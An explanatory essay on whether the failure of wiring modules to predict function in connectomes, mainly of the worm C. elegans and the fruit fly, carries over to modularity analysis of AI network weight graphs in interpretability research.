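# Connectomes and neural network weight graphs: which failures of modularity carry over to AI interpretability

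## What are connectomes and weight graphs, and what counts as a module?

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, usually with the number of contacts between each pair. A weight graph is the closest equivalent for an artificial neural network, the type of program behind current AI systems. Its nodes are the network's computing units, and researchers calculate its edges from the numbers the network learned in training. Neuroscientists and AI researchers both divide these graphs into modules, groups of nodes with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest, and both hope the modules correspond to functions. Neuroscientists have tried this for longer, with many disappointments. Whether AI researchers should expect the same disappointments depends on what caused them. Interpretability, the study of how AI networks work internally, has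 much better data than neuroscience, so some of the causes may be absent.

### Mapping a nervous system

A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along another fibre, the axon. Signals pass from one cell to the next at sites called synapses. The review *Gap junctions* describes two kinds of synapse. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases transmitter molecules into a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and receptors on the other side respond, so the contact has a direction. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, channels join two cells as little as 2 to 3 nanometres apart and let ions and other small molecules move freely between them.

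Seeing structures this fine requires an electron microscope. As Jain and Lichtman explain in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026), researchers usually cut the tissue into sections a thousandth the thickness of a hair, photograph every section and follow each fibre from picture to picture. People did this by hand for the first connectome, that of the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans*, and it took a decade. Software now does much of the tracing, and people correct its errors.

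The worm has 302 neurons, but its number of connections depends on the dataset. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses a long-established version with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. These reduce to 2,194 directed chemical connections and 514 undirected electrical ones, because one neuron often makes several synapses onto another. *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* compares two datasets for the same 302 neurons, an older one with 2,990 edges and a newer one with 6,334.

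In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published a map of the whole brain of one adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million chemical synapses between them. They estimate that the manual proofreading took about 33 person-years. Because automatic synapse detection makes mistakes, their own analyses count two neurons as connected only if at least five synapses link them, which leaves 2,700,513 connections. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) have since published the complete central nervous system of a male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. The female map leaves out electrical synapses, and no electron-microscopy map records everything that shapes a signal. These maps can still be analyzed as graphs in which neurons are the nodes and each edge carries a synapse count or some estimate of contact size.

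### Turning an AI network into a graph

In its simplest form an artificial network is a stack of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own, the bias, and puts the total through a fixed activation function. A common choice of function replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the unit's output is

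$$a = f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b\right)$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$. For a positive input, a positive weight raises the total and a negative weight lowers it, roughly as excitatory and inhibitory synapses do. The larger the weight's magnitude, the more a given input changes the total.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) represented simple layered networks as graphs with a node for each unit and an undirected edge between units in adjacent layers. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the learned weight. The graph omits biases and the signs of the weights, although both are saved with the network. It also doesn't depend on the inputs the trained network receives or on how active its units are.

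### Scoring a partition

In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman argues that a division of a graph's nodes into groups should be judged by whether fewer edges run between the groups than would be expected by chance. Simply counting those edges fails as a test because putting every node into one group leaves no edges between groups. Even if that division is ruled out, the one with the fewest edges between groups will often separate a single node from all the others.

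Chance then needs a definition. Newman imagines the same number of edges, $m$, placed at random, with allowance for the fact that some nodes have more edges than others. The number of edges a node has is its degree. Two nodes with degrees $k_i$ and $k_j$ can expect $k_i k_j / 2m$ edges between them, and modularity adds up actual minus expected edges over all pairs in the same group. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, write the score for any number of groups in a form equivalent to

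$$Q = \sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of edges in the graph, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees of that group's members. The bracket is the share of all edges that lie inside the group minus the share expected by chance. In a weighted graph, sums of weights replace the counts. Putting every node in a single group gives a score of 0, and the best score a graph can reach is at least 0 and always below 1 (McDiarmid and Skerman, *Modularity and random graphs*, 2025).

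The normalized cut, or n-cut, goes back to counting what leaves each group and repairs the count by division. For groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, Filan and colleagues compute

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its members' degrees. Each term is the share of the group's edge weight that goes outside, so a lower n-cut means a more modular partition. A lone node has no inside edges and contributes 1, the worst possible value, so the measure doesn't favor splitting off single nodes. Some papers, including *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), put a factor of one half in front, so anyone comparing published values has to check for it.

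For example, two triangles joined by one edge form a graph with seven edges. If each triangle is a group, each group contains three edges and its degrees sum to seven, so $Q = 2 \times (3/7 - 1/4) \approx 0.36$ and the n-cut is $1/7 + 1/7 \approx 0.29$. If the partition instead separates a node that isn't on the joining edge from the other five, $Q$ falls to about −0.04 and the n-cut rises to about 1.17.

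Maximizing modularity also determines the number of groups, whereas researchers using the n-cut normally choose that number, $k$, beforehand. Filan and colleagues mostly used twelve. Finding the exact best partition under either score is impractical for large graphs, so programs approximate it, often using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Despite the division in the n-cut, small groups of units that are almost detached from the rest can still distort the score. Some of Filan and colleagues' networks scored close to zero for this reason, and the researchers retrained those networks, reasoning that the score no longer reflected most of the network.

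### Why a score needs a null model

Programs of this kind return a partition for any graph, even a completely random one, as *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* points out. A score therefore means little until someone compares it with the scores of suitable random networks. Those networks, or the rule for generating them, are called the null model.

Modularity subtracts the edges expected by chance, which is correct for a partition chosen in advance. But the program picked this partition out of an enormous number because it scored best, and the subtraction doesn't account for that selection. Guimerà and colleagues measured the effect in random graphs of 200 nodes, where each pair had a 2% chance of an edge. A random division into seven equal groups puts about eight edges inside each group, but there are so many possible divisions that at least one typically has about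 36 edges inside each group. That division has a $Q$ of about 0.49, even though the graph has no structure. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range for networks with strong communities.

Local connections, like random fluctuation, can give a graph high modularity even when its nodes form no real groups. Guimerà and colleagues calculated the modularity of a chain in which each node connects only to its nearest neighbours. With 200 nodes and two neighbours on each side, the chain has about as many edges as the random graphs above, and their formula gives it a modularity of about 0.83. A comparison with random graphs would still count the chain as modular, because connections in a random graph don't depend on distance. Researchers can instead choose a null model that accounts for distance. Newman's *Finding community structure in networks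 using the eigenvectors of matrices* allows any expected number of edges between each pair of nodes, provided that the total matches the real graph. The choice matters for brains, where many neurons connect mainly to close neighbours.

The n-cut has no term for chance, so scores have to be compared with a null model. Twelve groups of equal volume, drawn without regard to the edges, would each lose about eleven-twelfths of their edge weight, for a total near 11. Filan and colleagues' simple layered networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. A lower score after training isn't enough to show modularity, because training makes weights unequal and a clustering program can exploit any unevenness. Their null model therefore uses fifty copies of the trained network, each with its weights shuffled within each layer. The copies keep the layers, the proportion of zero weights and the spread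 of weight sizes. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its copies, the difference must come from how training arranged the weights.

### From wiring to function

A functional module is a group of units that together perform an identifiable subtask, however they are connected. Its members could be spread across several wiring modules, and one wiring module could serve several subtasks. Researchers can use the same score to search for both kinds of module. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) applies Newman's modularity to AI networks to find functional modules, using edges that represent the similarity between two units instead of the weight between them.

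Both fields would like to infer function from wiring. If a group of nodes forms a module in the graph, they would like to conclude that those nodes do a job together, and a different job from that of the next module. This would save a great deal of work. Filan and colleagues hope that engineers could inspect a network's modules one at a time and combine what they learn into an understanding of the whole. Newman writes more cautiously that tightly knit groups in a metabolic network could provide evidence that different groups perform different functions with some independence.

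In neuroscience, the hope of inferring functions from modules rests partly on an analogy with electronics. The review *Connectomes* says that nobody could make meaningful progress in reverse-engineering a microprocessor without a detailed wiring diagram. That may well be right, but it only makes the diagram necessary, and inferring functions from modules requires the diagram to be very nearly sufficient. The vocabulary can easily blur the distinction between modules and functions. For example, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which presents a connectome of a fly's brain and nerve cord, describes long-range circuits as organized into "behavior-centric modules".

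Emmons (2024) made this inference for the worm in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*. He combined chemical and electrical synapses, included the muscles, and obtained a graph of 473 nodes and 6,951 edges weighted by the size of the contacts. An algorithm divided it into ten communities with a $Q$ of 0.517. The random graph with a $Q$ of 0.49 scored almost as high, but it is much sparser, and sparse random graphs score higher than dense ones. For an unweighted random graph with the same size and density as the worm's, an approximate formula from Guimerà and colleagues gives about 0.15. The comparison is rough, since uneven weights can also raise the score, but the worm's wiring very probably has modules in the graph sense.

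The functions of the ten modules are harder to establish. One module contains the neurons and muscles of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Three others contain sensory neurons that Emmons links to three kinds of search, for targets right at the nose, nearby, and farther away. He calls this a possible generalization and warns that the module boundaries vary with the algorithm and with an arbitrary threshold. One boundary splits the four neurons of the SIA class into two pairs that probably don't differ in function. The functional labels also depend heavily on earlier experiments and on the anatomy of individual cells, so a researcher with only the graph would have very little idea how to label the ten groups.

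### Where the comparison comes from

AI researchers have themselves compared artificial networks with connectomes, and judged artificial networks easier to study. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) remark in *Visualizing Weights* that neuroscientists will learn from a connectome only which weights are non-zero. They would still have to find out the sign and strength of each connection, both of which researchers can read directly from an artificial network. A month later Chris Olah, one of the co-authors, published *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note on why his job seemed so much easier than a neuroscientist's. He admitted to knowing little about neuroscience.

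Olah lists six advantages that researchers studying artificial networks have over neuroscientists. They can record every neuron's responses to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return to the same neurons for more. They have the weights as well as the connectome. Many networks reuse the same weights in many places, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. Early vision in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has about 1,000, compared with roughly 150 million in the human primary visual cortex. Researchers can start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron, which helps separate what causes the neuron to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside it. They can silence neurons, force them to a chosen value or edit individual weights. They can also all study the same network. Olah's colleagues all know unit 447 of layer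 4c in InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron will soon lose access to it, and nobody in another laboratory can examine it.

Olah writes that with all of this, researchers have in principle everything they need to reason through a network. In their article, Olah, Voss and colleagues write that anyone can observe every activation and weight, but the challenge is to determine what those values represent. Better data can remove failures caused by missing data, but it can't by itself fix an inference from wiring to function that would fail even with complete data.

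Olah was still making the case in 2026, in a keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written by a neuroscientist who attended, he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that researchers who cannot figure out the models probably cannot figure out the brain either. The attendee agreed that having all the weights and being able to freeze and reset a model allows far better-controlled experiments, but objected that artificial networks differ from brains in some fundamental ways. Olah's argument also does not work in reverse, because a failure to understand brains may come from difficulties that AI networks lack.

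All six advantages require access to the weights. Anyone can download InceptionV1, and some developers release the weights of their language models, but other companies keep theirs private. An outsider who uses a private model through a website or a paid interface can send it text and read its output, but cannot record or silence a unit or look up a connection. That person knows less about the model's wiring than a neuroscientist with the fly map knows about the fly's.

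## What have modules in connectomes failed to explain?

The most direct test of whether wiring modules match functions comes from *C. elegans*, because researchers have measured both how its neurons connect and how they influence one another. The modules matched the functions poorly. Neuroscientists have also found other kinds of failure, some of which come from the partitions themselves.

### Wiring and signalling in the worm

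*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compares two graphs of the same 188 neurons in the worm's head. The first is the connectome, which has 3,250 directed edges. The second is the signaling network, which comes from experiments that used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded calcium, a sign of activity, in the rest. It has 1,151 edges, one wherever activating a neuron reliably changed another's activity.

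Dvali and colleagues divided the wiring graph and the signalling graph with a stochastic block model, which groups neurons with similar patterns of connection. Neurons in such a group don't have to be densely connected to each other, but in most of these groups they were more densely connected to each other than to neurons in other groups. This gave 20 groups for the wiring and six for the signalling. The two partitions were compared using the adjusted Rand score, which depends on how many pairs of neurons both partitions put together or both keep apart. They scored 0.105, where identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

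Part of the shortfall comes from the unequal numbers of groups. Even if every wiring group fitted entirely inside one signalling group, partitions with these group sizes would score only about 0.45. In the published membership lists, two neurons from the same wiring group also share a signalling group about 37% of the time, compared with 18% for a random pair, so the wiring groups carry some information about signalling, but not much. When Dvali and colleagues forced both graphs into the same number of groups, the score fell to 0.002 with six groups and 0.014 with 20.

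The mismatch between signalling groups and wiring groups can be informative. One signalling group contains many of the worm's odor-sensing neurons together with interneurons that start backward movement, which looks like a path from sensation to action. The wiring partition puts the two sets in different groups. But noise in the signalling data probably exaggerates the disagreement. Calcium imaging misses weak responses, and a neuron's number of edges in the signalling graph correlates at 0.71 with how often the experimenters observed it.

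### Partitions that change with the method

Researchers haven't agreed on how many modules the worm's connectome has. Emmons found ten, *Topological Cluster Analysis Reveals the Systemic Organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome* gives five, and *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* gives four. Dvali and colleagues found 20 in the head alone. These studies didn't all use the same cells or the same version of the connectome, so the counts don't show how much of the variation is due to method.

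The effect of method is easier to see when the graph stays fixed. Many programs multiply the chance term in the modularity score by a resolution setting, $\gamma$:

$$Q_\gamma = \sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \gamma\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary modularity, and raising $\gamma$ favors smaller groups. For two triangles joined by one edge, treating each triangle as a group scores $6/7 - \gamma/2$, and putting all six nodes in one group scores $1 - \gamma$. The single group scores higher whenever $\gamma$ is below 2/7, or about 0.29, but nothing in the graph determines which $\gamma$ is right for finding functions.

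The same clustering algorithm can also group the same neurons differently each time it runs. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* simulated the worm's nervous system and grouped neurons by how similarly they responded to stimulation. Because the algorithm has a random element, the study ran the final grouping step fifty times, with the number of groups fixed at six. About 70% of the runs gave one type of partition and 30% gave another. The groups came from simulated activity, so the result is evidence about the clustering method and only indirectly about the wiring.

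Ordinary methods for finding groups can also miss groups that exist in a graph as sparse as the worm's connectome. *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* compared two kinds of walk on artificial graphs with known groups, built to the connectome's size and density. Walks that never turn straight back along an edge recovered the groups better than ordinary random walks did.

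How much modules explain also depends on the null model. In *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints*, about 69% of the worm's neurons fell in a module that matched their spatial cluster, so a null model that accounts for distance would probably leave less for the modules to explain.

### Neurons that belong to several circuits

A partition puts every neuron in exactly one group. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* lists the neurons in five well-studied worm circuits: forward movement, backward movement, chemical sensing, touch, and a form of steering in which the worm compares concentrations as it swings its head. The lists contain 123 different neurons, of which 29 appear in more than one circuit and ten of those appear in three. Counting each neuron once for every circuit it belongs to gives 162 memberships. A partition can preserve at most one membership per neuron, so any algorithm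 that produces one must lose at least 39 memberships, or 24%.

How serious this overlap is depends on what counts as a function. The two AVA neurons are listed under backward movement, chemical sensing and touch, but one could equally say that they have a single function, starting a reversal, which several senses can trigger. A module of reversal neurons would then be correct, and the overlap would come from listing circuits by behavior. The amount of overlap also depends on which neurons researchers include in each circuit. The same study left four classes of neuron out of its locomotion circuits, partly to limit overlap, and found that the forward and backward circuits shared far more cells when it included them.

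### Cortical areas with too many connections

In mammals, researchers often work with graphs whose nodes are areas of the cortex, each containing a great many neurons. Tracing studies in monkeys and mice have found connections between most of the pairs of areas they examined. This leaves a partition very little to work with. Suppose a large graph contains a fraction $\delta$ of all possible connections, more than half of them, and a researcher divides it into two equal groups. In the best case every missing connection lies between the groups, and the modularity is then about

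$$Q_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\delta} - 1\right)$$

With 90% of connections present, the modularity score can't exceed about 0.06. Brain areas might still have sharply different functions, but a graph that records only whether a connection exists would show hardly any boundary between them.

Boundaries between modules can reappear when connection strength is taken into account, since two groups of areas might have many weak connections between them but strong ones only within each group. The modules then depend on how accurately researchers can measure strength and how much weight they give to weak connections. This failure is milder than the one in the worm, because the modules are only weakly separated and no measurement of function has contradicted them.

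### Where modules and wiring have succeeded

The pharynx's wiring group clearly matches a group in the signalling graph, with 15 of its 20 neurons belonging to a single signalling group. Only two synaptic connections link the pharynx to the rest of the nervous system, and Dvali and colleagues suggest that we should expect only wiring features this pronounced to appear in signalling too. Even so, the pharynx had much stronger links to other groups in the signalling graph than in the wiring.

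Modules also match some known anatomy. Left and right partners of the same neuron type were 38 times more likely to share a wiring group than to fall in different ones, but only twice as likely to share a signalling group. Other anatomical divisions fit less well. According to *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, neurons closely related by cell lineage can belong to different modules.

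*Topological Cluster Analysis* goes further and claims that its clusters correspond to functional circuits already known from experiments. But the method used left-right symmetry as a cue when assigning neurons to clusters, so the match didn't come from the connections alone. Recognizing a known circuit in a cluster is also easier than predicting an unknown one.

In flies, the best evidence concerns wiring rather than modules. Turner, Mann and Clandinin (2021), in *The connectome predicts resting state functional connectivity across the Drosophila brain*, compared part of the fly connectome with recordings of activity across the brain. Regions with stronger direct connections tended to have more closely correlated activity. This relationship was weaker in some regions, including the mushroom body, where indirect connections mattered more. Such relationships between wiring and activity weaken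 as researchers divide the brain into smaller regions, so wiring that predicts correlations between regions may not predict them between single neurons. Two regions can also be active together because a third drives both.

### The sceptics and the defenders

In *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021), Gomez-Marin argues that connectomics promises too much. He objects to moving from a map at one level, the synapses, to an explanation at another, such as behavior or thought. He compares mapping a mouse brain to photographing every inch of a journey from Boston to Lisbon. The traveller could do this and still not know whether the trip was for a wedding or a funeral. He adds that the same circuit can produce different functions and that different circuits can produce the same function, so a wiring pattern doesn't identify a single function.

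Gomez-Marin accepts that connectomes can help explain simple motor patterns and that they have helped neuroscientists design experiments. But he also concludes that the worm's connectome taught researchers virtually nothing about the worm's behavior, which is hard to reconcile with those concessions. He lists very different things that connectomes lack, including cell types, chemical signals, the body and the environment, but doesn't say how much each contributes. We would need to separate these items to know whether AI researchers face the same problem.

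Defenders of connectomics rarely claim that a connectome is enough. *A Student's Guide to Neural Circuit Tracing* says that connectivity data won't explain the brain by themselves, but should help when combined with measurements such as synaptic strength and receptor types. It compares doubts about connectomics to early scepticism about the Human Genome Project. Gomez-Marin rejects this comparison because he thinks the genome project also failed to deliver what its advocates promised.

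A stronger reply comes from the laboratory that found the worm's modules inadequate. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a model by Matthew Creamer and colleagues, who trained it on part of the signalling data and allowed it to use only connections in the connectome. The model predicted responses outside its training data, including some between neurons with no direct synapse. Versions with scrambled wiring, or without the restriction, performed poorly. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, concludes that most signalling travels through the wired connections.

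The two results are compatible, because the exact pattern of connections can matter a great deal even if summarizing it as 20 groups discards most of what matters. Creamer's model also needed recordings of activity to learn what the connections do, so it doesn't show that anyone could predict the worm's signals from the connectome alone.

### Three kinds of cause

The failures have causes of three kinds.

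A missing measurement is a property of the mapped cells or connections that the map does not record. *Connectomes as constitutively epistemic objects* (Haueis and Slaby, 2017) discusses an early example. The 1986 worm map helped researchers relate neuron types to behaviors such as egg-laying, but they couldn't infer from it which synapses excite and which inhibit. A mapped synapse may have no effect if the receiving cell lacks the right receptor.

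An unmapped pathway is a route, other than the mapped synapses, by which one neuron influences another. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* attributes part of the difference between the worm's measured signals and those predicted from its anatomy to neuropeptides, small proteins that can spread from one neuron to another without a synapse. Synapses and gap junctions that the mapmakers missed are also unmapped pathways.

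An inference gap is a failure to infer function from groups in the wiring, and it can occur even when researchers have recorded everything. Signals cross several synapses, so grouping neurons by their direct connections may not group them by their effects. A group may also have a function that nobody has named. *Meeting the brain on its own terms* warns that a complete map could contain functionally important patterns that don't fit current categories of human thought.

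Experiments don't automatically reveal what a part of a network does, since disabling it may show only that it matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops it from singing properly, yet the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. In AI networks, when researchers disable attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), later components can partly compensate.

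A failure of modularity in connectomes carries over to an AI network only to the extent that its cause is present there. Missing connection signs are not a problem for anyone who has the network's weights, since the weights include the signs. But if an AI network has overlapping functions, dividing it into separate modules will misrepresent them, as it does in connectomes.

Most of the failures have more than one plausible cause:

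| Failure | Missing measurement | Unmapped pathway | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring groups differ from signalling groups | Some mapped synapses may have no effect | Chemical signals reach neurons without a synapse | Signals cross several synapses |
| Partitions change with the method | Uncertain strengths force arbitrary thresholds | Overlooked synapses alter the graph | The graph doesn't determine the resolution setting |
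| Neurons belong to several circuits | Little role | Chemical signals can switch a circuit between outputs | Each neuron can have only one group |
| Dense cortex shows few boundaries | Unknown strengths may hide boundaries | Little role | Areas can differ in function without a gap in the wiring |

Whether a failure carries over is therefore often a matter of degree. Dvali and colleagues suggest that synapses without effect, chemical signals and multi-step signalling may all contribute to the mismatch in the worm, and an AI network could have multi-step signalling without the other two. Nobody has determined how much of the 0.105 each cause accounts for, and a clean division may not be possible because the causes interact. For example, an unknown sign matters more when a signal crosses five synapses than when it crosses one.

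Creamer's model reproduced most of the signals using only the connectome, which is rough evidence that unmapped pathways account for a minority of them. But a trained model could reproduce a chemical signal by sending it through synapses that happen to join the same neurons, so this result may overstate how much of the signalling the wires carry. If the wires do carry most of it, missing measurements and the inference gap must explain more of the mismatch. Of these two, only the inference gap would remain for a researcher who can read every weight.

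## What does an electron-microscopy connectome leave out?

To judge how much of the worm's mismatch comes from missing measurements, we need to know what connectomes omit, and people often overstate the omissions. For example, *Visualizing Weights* claims that a connectome reveals only which weights are non-zero. Electron micrographs don't label synapses as excitatory or inhibitory, but neuroscientists can now use the images to predict the signs of most synapses in a fly's brain. In mouse cortex, the size of a synapse gives a fair idea of its strength. Other properties, such as how readily a neuron fires, are almost impossible to infer from the images.

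### From tissue to synapse counts

A connectome is made from the preserved tissue of a dead animal, so it records the shapes of the cells but not how they responded to one another. It also captures only a single moment. *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* points out that the number of contacts a neuron has changes with development and with plasticity, the adjustment of synapses over time.

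Electron microscope images show membranes, packets of transmitter, and dense patches of protein at synapses, but they don't identify particular molecules. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* that electron microscopy isn't directly compatible with labelling chosen molecules in the same tissue. The map therefore lacks receptors and ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. It usually lacks electrical synapses too, because finding them reliably takes especially high resolution, though the worm's map includes many.

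The programs that trace the fibres make two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and the neuron loses the connections on any piece that nobody reattaches. A merge fuses two neurons into one cell with the connections of both. Tavakoli and colleagues measured these errors in light-microscope images, where their automatic tracing was about as accurate as the best on electron micrographs. On 99 fibres that people had also traced by hand, their program, of a type developed for electron microscopy, made 413 splits and no merges. Automatic joining reduced the splits to 31. After people proofread the result, it had one merge, and 43 of 1,041 spines were still detached or attached to the wrong place. Spines are small knobs on dendrites that usually carry an excitatory synapse, so about 4% of these synapses were missing or misassigned.

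Maps of part of a brain also cut off every fibre where it leaves the imaged block. Many neurons are therefore incomplete in the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of a fly's brain.

Another program looks for synapses. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) had a person check 4,306 of its detections in the female fly's brain, and 32% were false. The sample included doubtful and confident detections in roughly equal numbers, so 32% isn't the error rate for the whole brain. Discarding the low-confidence detections removed about 60% of the false ones, but also about 13% of the real ones.

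Finally, researchers add up the synapses between each pair of neurons and often ignore pairs with only a few. Dorkenwald and colleagues required at least five. If detection misses 13% of real synapses at random, a pair with exactly five has about a 50% chance of keeping them all. The threshold would then exclude about half of these pairs, unless false detections offset the missed synapses, but it would still include pairs with dozens of synapses.

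A synapse-count threshold that suits flies could work very badly in other brains. Tavakoli and colleagues followed one stretch of dendrite in a mouse's hippocampus and found 303 contacts from 284 axons. Of these, 267 made one contact, 16 made two, and one made four. Requiring at least five synapses per connection would delete every input to that stretch, although some of the axons may contact the same neuron at other points.

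### Predicting signs from images

The sign of a synapse depends mainly on which transmitter the sending cell releases and which receptors the receiving cell has, according to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*. In mammalian cortex, researchers can often judge the sign by eye because, according to *Study of the Size and Shape of Synapses in the Juvenile Rat*, excitatory synapses generally have a thicker patch of protein on the receiving side than inhibitory ones.

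In insects, people can't reliably identify a neuron's transmitter from electron micrographs. They have to use genetic and staining methods that can take weeks for one cell type. These methods had identified the transmitter for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the fly's central brain.

Eckstein and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to identify a synapse's transmitter from electron-microscopy images, which people couldn't do. They collected 356 cell types with known transmitters from 21 earlier studies, located as many as they could in two fly maps, and cut out a 640-nanometre-wide cube of the image around each output synapse. The network learned to assign each cube to one of six transmitters: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, serotonin, dopamine or octopamine. They then tested it on neurons that weren't in the training data. In images of the whole brain, where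 people had marked the synapses by hand, it classified 87% of synapses correctly, averaged over the transmitters.

The method labels each neuron with the transmitter predicted most often across its synapses. This assumes Dale's principle, which holds that a neuron releases the same transmitters at all its synapses. The labels were correct for 94% of neurons. On the hemibrain, which has coarser images and automatically detected synapses, accuracy was 78% for individual synapses and 91% for neurons.

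The vote got 6% of neurons wrong, although each had more than 30 synapses in the test. If the network's mistakes were independent, a vote that large would almost never fail, so the mistakes must concentrate in particular neurons. For example, Kenyon cells, which belong to a memory centre called the mushroom body, release acetylcholine, but the network assigned them dopamine in both maps. Serotonin was the least reliable prediction, correct for only 33% of known serotonin cell types in the whole brain, probably because the hand-marked data contained just five serotonin neurons.

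Many fly neurons have a single counterpart on the other side of the brain, and the neurotransmitter predictions disagreed for only 2.5% of 1,586 such pairs. This suggests that random errors are rare, but if the network consistently misclassifies a cell type, it will usually be wrong on both sides. Comparison with experiments is a better check, and the predictions were right for 91% of 624 cell types. Some mistakes don't change whether a neuron is predicted to excite or inhibit, because the network most often confuses GABA with glutamate, and both usually inhibit in the fly's central brain.

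It isn't fully clear what the network detects. Eckstein and colleagues used a second network to alter images of synapses until the first changed its prediction, then compared the altered images with the originals. They found small differences, such as a brighter gap between the cells at acetylcholine synapses. But a simple program that used three of these features to distinguish acetylcholine, glutamate and GABA was only 52% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. The images evidently contain information about transmitters that no one has yet described.

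Electron microscopy doesn't directly record the sign of a connection (whether it is excitatory or inhibitory), but researchers can infer most signs with known error rates. The predictions cover 136,927 neurons, nearly the whole of the female fly's brain.

### When one label per neuron isn't enough

Dale's principle allows a neuron to release several transmitters, as long as it releases the same ones at all its synapses. Giving each neuron a single transmitter label also assumes that it has one main transmitter, which is probably false for some neurons. *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* examined 7,102 neurons from fly larvae and found 612 with active marker genes for both GABA and glutamate, and 361 with markers for both GABA and acetylcholine. Gene activity doesn't prove that a cell releases both transmitters, but if it does release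 both, neither label alone describes the full effect of its synapses.

Missing receptor information causes more trouble, because a transmitter's effect can depend on the receptor. In the fly, acetylcholine excites and GABA inhibits, but glutamate can do either. It excites muscles but mostly inhibits neurons in the central brain. Gene surveys suggest that about 15% of central-brain neurons use glutamate, so the sign of their outputs is uncertain.

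Knowing which receptor genes a target cell uses isn't enough to tell whether a particular synapse excites or inhibits it. Eckstein and colleagues estimate that about 80% of neurons in the central brain have active genes for both an inhibitory glutamate receptor and at least one excitatory one. The synapse's effect may depend on which receptors are present there, and in what proportion.

The same synapse counts in one fly steering circuit could produce a turn in either direction, depending on whether glutamate excites or inhibits its targets. Activating a neuron called MBON26 makes the fly turn. MBON26 connects to DNa03, a neuron that controls turning, both directly and through an intermediate cell that probably releases glutamate. If glutamate only inhibits in this circuit, the fly should turn toward the side of the activated neuron. If it only excites, the fly should turn the other way.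 Eckstein and colleagues suspect that it inhibits one target and excites another, which would produce a stronger turn to the opposite side, but this is still a hypothesis.

The same problem occurs in the worm. Its odor-sensing neuron AWC releases glutamate onto two interneurons, inhibiting AIY and exciting AIB because the two cells have different receptors. AWC's outputs therefore can't all be assigned the same sign, even though the neuron follows Dale's principle.

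More accurate connection signs would help a great deal in predicting activity, but they would change the modules only if the method for finding modules used signs. The modularity score and the n-cut, as researchers usually apply them to connectomes, ignore signs. Errors in connection strength and missing connections do affect these methods, because they change the graph that the methods divide.

### Size and number as guides to strength

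The strength of a connection is how much a signal from one cell changes the voltage of the next. Schuhknecht, in a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, uses a standard model in which the average response is

$$\mu = N \times P \times Q$$

Here $N$ is the number of sites where the connection can release transmitter, $P$ is the probability that a site releases it when a signal arrives, and $Q$ is the response to one release. A connectome contains the number of synapses between the cells and often their sizes. These are related to $N$, $P$ and $Q$ but don't directly give any of them. Release probability is a particular problem. *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses using an ultrastructural measurement* (Branco, Marra and Staras, 2010) describes it as critical to synaptic strength and difficult to measure directly at single synapses.

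*Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021) reports measurements of synapse size and strength in the same connections between excitatory neurons in the mouse somatosensory cortex. Strength rose linearly with size, so researchers can estimate the strengths of synapses in an electron-microscopy map from their sizes.

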